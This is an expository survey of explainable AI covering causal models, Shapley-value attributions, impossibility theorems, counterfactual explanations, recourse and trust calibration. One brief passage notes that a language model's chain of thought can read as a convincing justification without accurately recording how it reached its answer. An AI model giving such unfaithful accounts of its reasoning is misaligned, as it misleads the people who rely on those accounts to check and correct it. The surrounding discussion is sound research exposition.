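# Causal Explanations of AI Systems and Whether Explanations Calibrate Trust

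## What causal explanations and calibrated trust are

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to explain to people why an AI system gave a particular output. These explanations are needed because nobody writes the rules that a system learns from data, and a large neural network contains far too many numbers for anyone to read the rules from them. One line of XAI research aims to produce explanations that state causes, where many existing methods report only correlations. A second aims to help people trust a system as much as it deserves and no more.

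### A refusal and two questions

Suppose a bank uses a learned model to score loan applications and refuses an applicant because her score is low. When she asks why, she may want to know which entries on her form lowered the model's score, and by how much. Or she may want to know what she could do to get a new application approved. These questions are easy to confuse, and a correct explanation of the model's score can be bad advice about what to do.

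One such dispute reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reports that an Austrian telephone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), entitles people in that position to an explanation. The data controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This would tell the customer how the model's result depends on the data, but not whether they could change their own data.

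### Attributions and counterfactual explanations

Most explanations of AI models are post-hoc, meaning that a method separate from the model's own computation produces them after training. The alternative is to train a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, recommend readable models wherever possible, but they consider extracting a tree that is both simple and accurate from an opaque model to be an open problem.

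One large family of post-hoc methods produces feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. For the refused applicant, an attribution might give her savings a large negative score and her income a small one. Two widely used methods are LIME, which fits a simple model around the case being explained, and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. For images, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels.

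Longo and colleagues describe a case where this works well. A heatmap shows that a classifier identifies horse pictures by a copyright watermark that often appears on them, which anyone can see is wrong. A heatmap is harder to interpret when it highlights the teeth of a twenty-year-old whom the model classes as a young adult, because either the whiteness of the teeth or the smile may have mattered. The scores only show which part of the image mattered, so the viewer has to infer why.

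A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. Methods for generating one usually search for the smallest sufficient change, so the applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with an income of 54,000 euros. This is close to what the Court had in mind. However, the name is unfortunate because "counterfactual" has a quite distinct meaning in the theory of causation, as Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) point out in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*. The difference matters for anyone who wants to act on the explanation.

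### Structural causal models and three levels of question

This theory is largely the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its central object is the structural causal model. *Position* (Karimi, 2026), which argues that explainable AI is a causal problem in disguise, writes the model as a tuple of four parts, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. V is the set of variables the model accounts for, and U is the set of background factors it leaves unexplained. F contains an equation for every variable in V, of the form V = f(pa(V), U_V), where pa(V) stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and U_V for its own background factors. P(U) is a probability distribution over the background factors. The equations have a direction, so income can produce savings without savings producing income.

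A deliberately crude example for the loan, with money in thousands of euros, might run as follows. Income depends on years in work and on background factors. Savings follow the equation

savings = 0.2 × income + 0.1 × years in work + u,

where u covers everything else about the person, such as thrift or an inheritance. The bank's model approves an application if income + 2 × savings comes to at least 74. The applicant has worked for ten years, earns 40 and has savings of 10. Her total is 60, and the bank refuses her.

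Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels. With Y for the decision and I for income, they look like this:

- Association, P(Y = approved | I = 50). Among the applicants who happen to earn 50, what share gets approval?
- Intervention, P(Y = approved | do(I = 50)). What share would get approval if something from outside set every applicant's income to 50 and its effects followed?
- Counterfactual, Y_{I=50}(u). What would the decision have been for this one applicant, with her own background factors u, had her income been 50?

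Association and intervention give different results here because years in work increase both income and savings. People who earn 50 have generally worked longer and saved more, so their approval rate is higher than a pay rise alone would produce. Carloni and colleagues illustrate the levels with a heated apartment: seeing that the heating is on, turning it on, and wondering how the rooms would have felt if one had kept it off. They also report Pearl's view that conventional classification and regression remain at the level of association.

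Computing the counterfactual takes three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background factors from what happened: 10 = 8 + 1 + u, so u = 1. Action sets income to 50. Prediction reruns the equations with these values. Savings become 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, the total is 50 + 24 = 74, and the loan is approved.

So an income of 50 would have been enough. The counterfactual explanation gave 54 because it changed the income entry on the form and left savings at 10. That figure is correct for the bank's formula, but in the applicant's life higher pay also raises savings. The figure could just as easily be too low. If the better-paid job meant moving to a more expensive city and her savings shrank, she could reach 54 and be refused again. Researchers use the word recourse for actions that a person can take in the world to obtain a different decision. Finding recourse requires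 access to the model and equations for how things in the world affect each other, such as how income affects savings.

"Causal explanation" can therefore refer to either of two systems, which Karimi distinguishes by the kind of question asked. "Why are most successful applicants male?" concerns the causal model of the world. A question about internal architecture or weights concerns the causal model of the AI system itself, and for a neural network the variables V are then its layers and outputs. An engineer who has the network can easily set an internal value, run it again and observe the result, but nobody can rerun an applicant's career this way. Carloni and colleagues note that to learn the world's equations from records alone, researchers generally need assumptions that are hard to verify, such as the absence of unmeasured common causes.

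*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that should give the right answers to a chosen set of causal questions about the system. One such question is how a network's outputs would be distributed if someone set a particular internal unit to a particular value. Under this definition, the quality of an explanation depends on which questions its maker chose. Unless those questions rule out all but one explanation, several incompatible causal explanations of the same network can fit equally well.

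### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. The Court demands faithfulness when it refers to the procedure "actually applied". But a reader who has only the explanation can judge only its plausibility, because checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

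Longo and colleagues cite the criticism that XAI often puts comprehensibility ahead of faithfulness, and they describe two ways this can do harm in fields such as medicine. A doctor may reject correct advice because the explanation looks faulty or irrelevant, or accept wrong advice because the explanation is persuasive. They also suggest that an employer could deliberately use a model to discriminate systematically while giving borderline plausible explanations to avoid detection.

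The gap is harder to see when systems write their own explanations. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, reads as a fluent justification, and readers tend to take it as a record of how the model reached its answer, even though fluency is no evidence that the record is accurate.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The vocabulary of trust comes from research on autopilots, process controllers and other machines that work under human supervision. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as a physician accepting a medical AI's predictions (an example from Benk, Kerstan and colleagues' *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, 2023).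 Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust the automation and still not engage it, because time is short or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A questionnaire about trust and a count of accepted recommendations can therefore give different results, and neither can substitute for the other.

Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

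Trustworthiness, by contrast, is the degree to which a system does what people rely on it to do. Calibrated trust rises and falls with it. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts every system about equally has poor resolution, even if her level of trust is right on average. Trust can also fail to distinguish between cases within one system. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, a loan officer who accepts 80 per cent of its recommendations looks well calibrated, but she may be rejecting correct recommendations and accepting wrong ones.

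*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A correlation between the two is not enough. In the paper's example, well-funded projects tend to have both accurate models and polished interfaces, so a user who trusts a system for its polished interface will often be trusting an accurate model. But if somebody degraded the model and left the interface alone, she would trust the system just as much. Her trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model is accurate.

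The definition has the same form as the do-operator, since it involves intervening on trustworthiness and checking whether trust changes. Jacovi and colleagues turn it into a test in which researchers measure trust, make the model actually better or worse (or replace it with an oracle that is always right), and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. They also insist that the user must have something at stake, because asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They called the study of unwarranted trust underdeveloped, and their test offers a way to study it experimentally by varying the quality of the model while holding the look of the explanation constant.

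Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups of applicants than for others. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't make the model more accurate, but it gives the user good reason to trust some outputs and doubt others. They argue that trust can arise from a model's reasoning in this way only if the user understands the model's true reasoning process and that process matches the user's prior idea of good reasoning for the task. The first condition connects research on causal explanations with research on calibrated trust, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation can raise trust but cannot warrant it in this way. The second condition means that even a faithful explanation may not be enough, since a layperson who doesn't know how to assess credit risk gains little from an accurate account of how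 a model does it.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, grant that calibration remains the dominant way to frame decisions made with AI support, but argue that researchers apply it too widely. It presupposes a known correct answer and a fixed decision problem. In their example, a hiker asks a tool for the shorter of two paths, gets the right answer, follows it through a storm and falls on wet ground. Whether she trusted the tool appropriately is hardly the most important question about what happened. The objection is strong for open-ended advice, but weaker for loan defaults or diagnoses that a later test confirms, because the outcome eventually shows who was right. Even a loan officer, though, has aims besides predicting default, and a well-calibrated rate of accepting the tool's predictions does not measure whether those aims are met.

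### The research agenda and its two claims

The XAI 2.0 manifesto by Longo and colleagues is the fullest statement of the research agenda that joins causes and trust. They brought together researchers from computer science, philosophy, psychology and human-computer interaction, and set out 28 open problems in nine categories, with suggested directions for solving each problem.

One of these problems is uncovering causality to give explanations people can act on. The manifesto argues that off-the-shelf post-hoc methods fail to separate the correlations in a learned model from causation between the observed variables and the prediction. It is therefore doubtful whether people should act on the resulting explanations, for example when a model gives the probability that a production facility will fail and a manager has to decide what to do. Few causal approaches exist because causal relationships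 are extremely hard to find in observational data. The manifesto's suggestions include using generative models to produce more realistic and feasible counterfactuals, and linking learning algorithms to stored expert knowledge of causes and effects.

Longo and colleagues discuss the problem of trust under the heading of multi-faceted explanations. They argue that an explanation should describe how the model works and also justify the reliability of an output, including its safety, lawfulness and fairness. If the explanation omits these properties, it will fail to calibrate users' trust correctly. One of their suggestions is that a system should give fuller justifications whenever its measured trustworthiness falls below a set threshold.

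The manifesto sets out what a group of experts thinks is worth doing, and it acknowledges how little evidence supported their hopes. It cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 works on counterfactual explainers included any evaluation with people, and it criticizes existing user studies for poor reproducibility and inappropriate statistics. Yet elsewhere it states, with little argument, that understanding AI-supported medical decisions can help to calibrate trust and reliance.

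That leaves two claims to test. The first, about causes, is that researchers can build explanations that state what in a model produced its output and, where people need to act, which changes in the world would change that output. The second, about trust, is that people who receive explanations trust and rely on a system more when it is right, and less when it is wrong, than people who see the same advice without an explanation (AI-only support).

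## Formal results on feature scores

Feature attributions have exact definitions, so researchers can settle some questions about them by proof. The proofs bear on the claim that explanations can state causes. Most of them concern the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP. Several versions of this rule are in use. They differ in how they treat features whose values are supposed to be unknown, and they can give the same features of the same model quite different scores.

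### The Shapley value

An attribution takes the difference between the model's prediction f(x) for one case and its average prediction over the data, and divides it among the features. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) describe this as going from knowing none of the feature values to knowing all of them, one feature at a time.

Write v(S) for the prediction one would expect when only the features in the set S are known. When feature i joins the set, the expected prediction moves from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}), and that movement is the contribution of i. Since it depends on which features came earlier, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

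φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all n features, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A feature that never changes v gets a score of zero, and two features that always change v by the same amount get equal scores.

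All of these guarantees are relative to v, and the formula leaves v open. A bank's model cannot score a form with half the boxes empty, so anyone who wants to compute v(S) has to fill in the absent features and average the results. There are three main ways to do it:

- Conditioning draws the absent features from cases that share the known values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The results are conditional Shapley values.
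- Intervening on the model's inputs draws the absent features from the whole dataset, whatever the known values are. The results are marginal Shapley values.
- Intervening in the world sets the known features from outside and lets the absent ones respond, so v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The results are causal Shapley values.

### A two-feature example

Take a model f(X1, X2) = X1, which ignores its second input. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, their correlation is 0.8, and the input to explain is (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the two features' scores must add up to 1.

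Three of the four values of v are the same under every method. With nothing known, v is 0. With X1 known, or both features known, it is 1. Only v({2}), the expected prediction when X2 alone is known, is in dispute. Putting the other three into the formula gives

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − v({2})) and φ₂ = ½ (v({2}) − 0) + ½ (1 − 1),

so X2 gets half of v({2}) and X1 gets the rest.

Under conditioning, v({2}) is the average of X1 among cases where X2 is 1, which is 0.8. The scores are then 0.6 for X1 and 0.4 for X2, even though the model ignores X2. Under intervention, setting X2 to any value leaves the average of X1 at 0, so v({2}) is 0 and the scores are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2.

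Under an intervention in the world, the scores depend on which feature causes the other. If X2 causes X1, setting X2 to 1 raises X1 to 0.8 on average, and the scores are again 0.6 and 0.4. If X1 causes X2, setting X2 does not change X1, just as pushing up a thermometer's needle does not warm the room, and the scores are 1 and 0.

All of these results are calculated correctly, but the methods measure different things. Conditional values measure how much knowing a feature helps an observer guess the prediction, and knowing that X2 is 1 does help. That 0.4 is not evidence that the model uses X2, however. An auditor who wants to know which features the model computes from needs the marginal values. Causal values measure how much the prediction would change if something changed the feature in a person's life and the consequences followed. When X2 causes X1, all of X2's 0.4 is an indirect effect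 through X1.

### What each version needs to know

Marginal Shapley values require no knowledge of what causes what in the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) gives the causal argument for them, which Heskes and colleagues summarize. The number in the income box of a form is a separate variable from the applicant's actual income, so changing that number affects neither her actual income nor the number in the savings box. Intervening on some inputs therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and the do-operator reduces to drawing values for the absent features from the whole dataset.

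Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, use an example from Janzing and colleagues to show that conditional Shapley values can credit a variable that has no effect on the outcome. A hidden factor, such as hot weather, drives both shark attacks and ice cream sales, and profit depends only on sales. Each variable is either high (1) or low (0), with equal probability. In a month when shark attacks, sales and profit are all high, profit is 0.5 above its average, and conditional Shapley values attribute half of that increase to shark attacks.

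Heskes and colleagues accept that marginal values explain the algorithm but find them poor explanations of a prediction. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature, and relies almost entirely on temperature. An autumn day and a winter day, both at 13 degrees, get almost the same marginal explanation. But 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter, and most people would mention that. Marginal values contain only direct effects, so a root cause that works through other features gets no credit.

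In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020) proposed a method that averages only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. It requires a causal ordering of the features, which may be partial, and fills in absent features by conditioning. If X2 causes X1 in the two-feature example, only the order with X2 first remains, so X2, the root cause, gets 0.8 and X1 gets the remaining 0.2.

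Heskes and colleagues raise two problems with this. If a hidden common cause produces the correlation, neither feature precedes the other, and the method falls back on the conditional scores, which attribute to X2 an effect it does not have. Adding a causal arrow of zero strength can also change the scores abruptly. For a model that computes the exclusive-or of two independent coin flips, each flip gets 0.25 when the output is 1. Declaring that the first flip precedes the second changes the scores to 0 and 0.5, although the coins and the model are unchanged.

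Their own causal Shapley values keep all the orders and use the do-operator to fill in absent features. For this they need to know which groups of features come before which. Within a group, they need to know whether the features affect each other or share a hidden cause. The scores for the two-feature example, with X1 first in each cell, then look like this:

| Version | X2 causes X1 | X1 causes X2 | Hidden common cause |
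|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Marginal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Causal | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) introduced do-Shapley values in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-Interventions*. These apply the same formula with v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y can be an outcome in the world, such as whether the applicant repays. Such outcomes are harder to explain than a model's output, which can be recomputed for any input, because repayment may depend on unrecorded factors, some of which may also influence the features. The analyst needs a causal graph that includes the outcome, and enough assumptions to work out the effects of interventions from the data.

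The scores are also hard to compute, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, a 2026 conference paper by Witter, Parafita and colleagues, reduces the work by using the causal graph. In a chain A → B → Y, setting A makes no difference to Y once B is fixed, so the subsets {B} and {A, B} have the same value and need only one computation. The number of distinct values ranges from about n to 2ⁿ, depending on the graph.

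### Why a score may be no better than a guess

Suppose the analyst only wants to know about the model, and so uses marginal values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, in general, the analyst cannot infer from a score of 10 for income that more income would raise the output, or from a score of zero that income does not matter.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over some baseline data. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature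 along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose a bank scores applicants on income alone, the average score is 50, and an applicant who earns 40,000 euros gets 60. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 10, the difference between her score and the average. In one possible model, the score rises with income between 35,000 and 45,000 euros, while in another it falls over that range. Both models give 60 at 40,000 euros, and their curves bend outside that range so that both average 50. The attribution for income is 10 in both models, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether a pay rise would help her.

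The construction extends to many features because, by linearity, adding inputs that the model ignores leaves the attribution for income at 10. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near x and any attribution value, there is a model with that behaviour and that attribution.

They then treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with income near x, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule h that takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it. Both count the worst case over the models in question. Since a rising model and a falling model can share the attribution φ, the rule must treat them alike. If h(φ) = t, specificity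 is at most 1 − t and sensitivity at most t, so that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who never looks at the model and rejects the null hypothesis with probability t achieves a specificity of exactly 1 − t and a sensitivity of exactly t. So nobody can guarantee that a test based on the attribution does better than guessing.

The proof assumes that some of the baseline data lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, which is nearly always true, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain curves that bend as the construction requires. Networks of ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet the second condition at moderate size. Linear models do not, and their attributions do show which way the output moves. The theorem would also not apply to this question if a bank could guarantee that its score never falls as income rises, because that would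 rule out the model whose score falls.

These results are worst cases, and training may never produce the pairs of models they describe. Any summary of a model discards something, so some different models will always share one, but Bilodeau and colleagues argue that their pairs differ in exactly the behaviour the user wants to learn about. They also prove an average-case result for a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the model's slope at x = 1 between a quarter and half of the time. In nearly all their experiments on trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing.

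The theorem doesn't formally cover every version of the Shapley value. Conditional values violate this strong form of linearity whenever features are correlated. In the two-feature example, X2 contributes nothing to the model's formula but still gets a score of 0.4. Causal values do the same if X2 causes X1. But all versions give the same scores for a model with a single feature, and all of them fail on the two bank models.

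The Shapley value of 10 correctly reports that the applicant scores 10 points above the average. It doesn't describe what would happen if her income changed, so the error seems to lie with readers who infer that it does. Readers do make this inference, sometimes with a lot at stake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

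Their remedy is to ask the model directly. If the question is whether the output responds to a feature, change the feature, run the model and look. For models whose output changes by at most L per unit of input, they give a test that never raises a false alarm. With n runs, it detects a change of at least ε within a distance δ with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect a single influential feature 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features the user varies together, and testing ten pixels of a suspected watermark takes about 20,000. For very small changes, the gradient (the model's local slope) is reliable and takes much less computation. With either method, the applicant learns only how the bank's formula responds to a changed form, which is not enough to find recourse.

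### Scores for one particular case

Conditional values belong to the level of association, and marginal, causal and do-Shapley values belong to the level of intervention. For the third level, Lee and colleagues add counterfactual Shapley values, which score the causes of an event that has happened, using everything known about the case.

In their example, a woman gets a flu shot and catches the flu anyway. 91 per cent of people would catch the flu without the shot and 1 per cent with it, the shot never causes the flu, and 10 per cent of people get the shot. The conditional and interventional Shapley values for the shot are both −0.81. This score describes the shot's average effect well, but it is an odd explanation of her illness, because anyone who falls ill despite the shot would also have fallen ill without it. The shot therefore had no effect in her case, and its counterfactual Shapley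 value is 0.

The calculation follows the abduction, action and prediction steps, except that the action sets a group of features Z to values drawn from the population. Lee and colleagues call the average resulting change in the outcome the "natural total effect" of Z. A single feature's contribution is how much adding it to Z changes this effect, and the Shapley formula averages that over all orders in which features can be added. In the two-feature example, the results equal the causal Shapley values, whichever way the arrow points. The two differ when a feature's effect varies from person to person, as with the flu shot. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes an unrelated method with a similar name, which changes the baseline data that SHAP uses and requires no causal model of the world.

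Lee and colleagues propose three conditions for a good attribution. First, a feature that could not have affected the outcome, given what is known about the case, should get a score of zero. Second, a feature should get a non-zero score whenever any method that meets the first condition would give it one. Third, abnormal causes should count for more, so that lightning explains a forest fire better than oxygen does. They prove that their values meet all three conditions, except in the rare models where positive and negative effects cancel exactly, and they report that no earlier method does. Because they chose the conditions themselves, these results support their method less strongly than they seem to. Their comparison also has at least one flaw. They list LIME as meeting the first condition, but in one of their own examples LIME gives a non-zero score to a feature that had no effect.

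An experiment with coloured digits illustrates what the third level adds. In the training images, hue was correlated with the digit, except that every zero was white. One classifier learned from the colour images and another from greyscale copies. The two classifiers had identical conditional values, even though only one used colour. Their interventional values differed, but these also attributed importance to hue for the white zeros, where changing the hue changes nothing. For those zeros, the range that Lee and colleagues computed for the counterfactual value always contained 0.

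They could compute only a range because the third level requires so much knowledge. For example, half of the patients who receive a treatment might recover, and so might half of those who don't. The treatment may affect nobody, or it may cure half of the people and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. Both possibilities produce identical records, and even a randomized trial could not distinguish them. Yet if a treated patient recovered, the treatment did not cause the recovery in the first case but did in the second.

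Lee and colleagues generalize this result as the Explanatory Impossibility Theorem. When variables are binary and every combination of values can occur, observational data alone provide no information about any counterfactual Shapley value. They prove this by constructing two causal models that fit the data equally well, one with the score at its maximum and the other with it at its minimum. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, cite a 2026 edition of the report titled *Improving causal explanations*. They describe the theorem more broadly, as showing that no method, including SHAP and LIME, satisfies all the conditions without causal assumptions.

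The 2025 theorem concerns explanations of outcomes in the world, such as why a patient recovered or a borrower defaulted. It does not apply to the output of a deterministic model, because such a model always gives the same output for the same input, so some combinations of inputs and output never occur. To explain the output of a model that we can rerun, we still need to know how the features affect each other.

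### Learning causal scores from data

Flaxman and colleagues try to estimate causal scores from nothing more than a table of data. They want to know which features would change the real outcome if somebody manipulated them, and for each feature they define an intervention effect:

τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / σ_Y,

with the features on a standard scale and σ_Y the standard deviation of the outcome. This can differ from a SHAP score in either direction. In a chain X1 → X2 → Y, a predictor that sees X2 hardly needs X1, so SHAP gives X1 a low score even though changing it would change Y. And a feature that is an effect of the outcome, such as a symptom of the disease being predicted, can get a very high SHAP score although changing it would do nothing.

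Their system, FADO, is a neural network with 14.2 million parameters. They trained it to predict effects from a table alone, using synthetic tables generated from random structural causal models whose true effects are known. On 500 new synthetic models of each kind, its estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. This comparison somewhat favors FADO because SHAP is designed to measure a different quantity. LiNGAM, an established method for discovering causal graphs, did slightly better than FADO on linear data with non-Gaussian noise, the kind of data it was designed for. FADO also did better than do-Shapley values on three of five kinds of model, even though do-Shapley had access to the true causal model. Both kinds on which FADO did worse had hidden common causes.

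Flaxman and colleagues prove that the ideal version of FADO returns the average effect over all the causal models compatible with the table, weighted by how common each model was in training. As data accumulate, this average converges to the true effect if the compatible models all agree on it, but to a weighted average of differing effects if the data alone do not determine the answer.

The two-feature example is a case of the second kind. When X1 and X2 are both normal, the data have the same distribution whether X2 causes X1 or X1 causes X2, so no sample, however large, can show which column of the table applies. Suppose X1 is the outcome and X2 the feature. The effect τ is 1.6 if X2 causes X1 and 0 if X1 causes X2. An estimator trained on equal numbers of both cases would output 0.8, which is wrong in either case.

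Tests on real records gave mixed results. Flaxman and colleagues used data from an e-mail marketing experiment that had randomly assigned who received an e-mail, and added a decoy column equal to the outcome, a website visit, plus noise. The decoy's true effect is zero, because editing the record of a visit does not make anyone visit the website. SHAP ranked the decoy first. FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03, and estimated the effect of the e-mail itself at −0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.09. Flaxman and colleagues defined success as an accurate estimate for the e-mail and roughly zero for the decoys, so FADO failed this test. It did better on 124 real randomized trials without decoys, where its estimates correlated with the trial results at 0.85. CausalPFN, which is built to estimate the effect of one designated treatment, reached 0.96.

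### Scores for a partly known graph

Most analysts have partial causal knowledge. They may be sure that age affects income and not the reverse, but have no idea how income and health are related. The useful research direction is to find scores that use this partial knowledge without assuming more.

One approach, proposed in *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, is to learn the set of causal graphs that fit the data equally well and compute causal Shapley values for each graph. The user then gets a list of explanations, which in the two-feature example is (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0). The list is still informative, since X1 gets the higher score in both entries and X2 never gets more than 0.4. A hidden common cause would give (1, 0), which is already on the list. Averaging the two entries to get (0.8, 0.2) would hide both where the graphs disagree and where they agree.

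The number of candidate graphs can grow very quickly with the number of features, and a long list is unmanageable, so it would help to know which pieces of causal knowledge matter most. Witter and colleagues show that if an analyst can determine the effect of intervening on each feature separately, she can determine the do-Shapley values without establishing the effect of every combination of features. With twenty features, she has to justify twenty effects instead of one for each of more than a million combinations.

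Such scores would also need a reliable measure of uncertainty. Flaxman and colleagues rerun FADO on random resamples of the table and find that the features whose estimates vary most also have the largest errors. Dropping those features sharply reduced the average error. But resampling mainly detects error from too little data. Given a very large sample of the two normal features, every resample would give about 0.8, and the interval around that wrong answer would be narrow. Measuring uncertainty about the graph requires comparing graphs, as in the list. The comparison also shows an analyst where an experiment would be worth running. In the two-feature example, changing X2 at random and watching X1 would determine whether X2's score should be 0.4 or zero.

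## Formal results on counterfactual explanations and causal models

Even a correct causal score does not show the refused applicant what to change, because it measures how much a feature contributed to the decision, not what value she would need for approval. A counterfactual explanation provides such a value, such as the income of 54,000 euros, but does not account for how a pay rise would affect her savings.

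### The nearest changed input

Most methods for generating counterfactual explanations solve some version of a problem that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell posed in 2017. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, write it as a search for the change δ that minimizes

ℓ( h(x ⊕ δ), y′ ) + λ · θ(δ).

Here x is the applicant's form, h is the model, x ⊕ δ is the form after the change δ, and y′ is the output she wants. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output is from y′, θ measures the size of the change, and λ balances the two. With λ small enough, the solution is the smallest change that produces the output she wants.

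A counterfactual explanation gives a rejected applicant the nearest form that the bank would have approved. People who treat it as advice make two further assumptions, which Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) spell out in *Algorithmic Recourse*. They assume that the applicant can change the listed features without anything else on the form changing, and that a larger change on the form always takes more effort.

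Both assumptions can fail when features affect each other. Suppose a model predicts rice yields, and the nearest counterfactual for a farming team is the same paddy at a higher altitude. The team can move uphill, but the temperature drops by about one degree for every 100 metres of altitude, so the new paddy will also be colder and its predicted yield may be no better.

### The loan example

In Karimi and colleagues' main example, a bank grants a loan if

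salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000.

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in her account. Her total is 200,000, so she is 25,000 short. A search that treats the two features as independent finds that a salary of $100,000 would be enough, or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save part of what they earn:

balance = 0.3 × salary + u.

Abduction finds the applicant's own background term, u = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Action sets her salary to $85,000. Prediction then gives a balance of 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000 and a total of 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so the bank approves the loan. A $10,000 raise is enough, rather than the $25,000 that the independent search returned, because each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the total directly and 1.50 through savings.

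If she did reach a salary of $100,000, her balance would rise to $32,500 and her total to 262,500, far more than she needs. Her form would match the one in the counterfactual explanation only if she saved none of the raise. Karimi and colleagues prove more generally that acting on a counterfactual explanation is certain to produce the form it describes only if the features the person changes have no effect on other features. In this example, raising her balance meets that condition, but raising her salary does not because it also raises her balance.

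They propose searching over actions instead of forms, to find the interventions that lead to approval with the least effort once all their consequences have followed. They prove that these interventions never take more effort than acting on the nearest counterfactual. This follows almost directly, because the search includes the actions that a counterfactual suggests. In the loan example, they measure effort by the size of each change relative to the range of the feature. On that scale, the nearest counterfactual is the balance of $30,000, and reaching it takes about twice as much effort as the $10,000 raise.

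Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on a German credit dataset. The model classified a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years. The search over actions recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 refused applicants, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39 per cent more effort than the recommended actions under one model and 65 per cent more under another. The researchers fitted the causal equations by linear regression and assumed they were correct, so these figures show how much effort a known causal model would save, but not that the advice would work for real borrowers.

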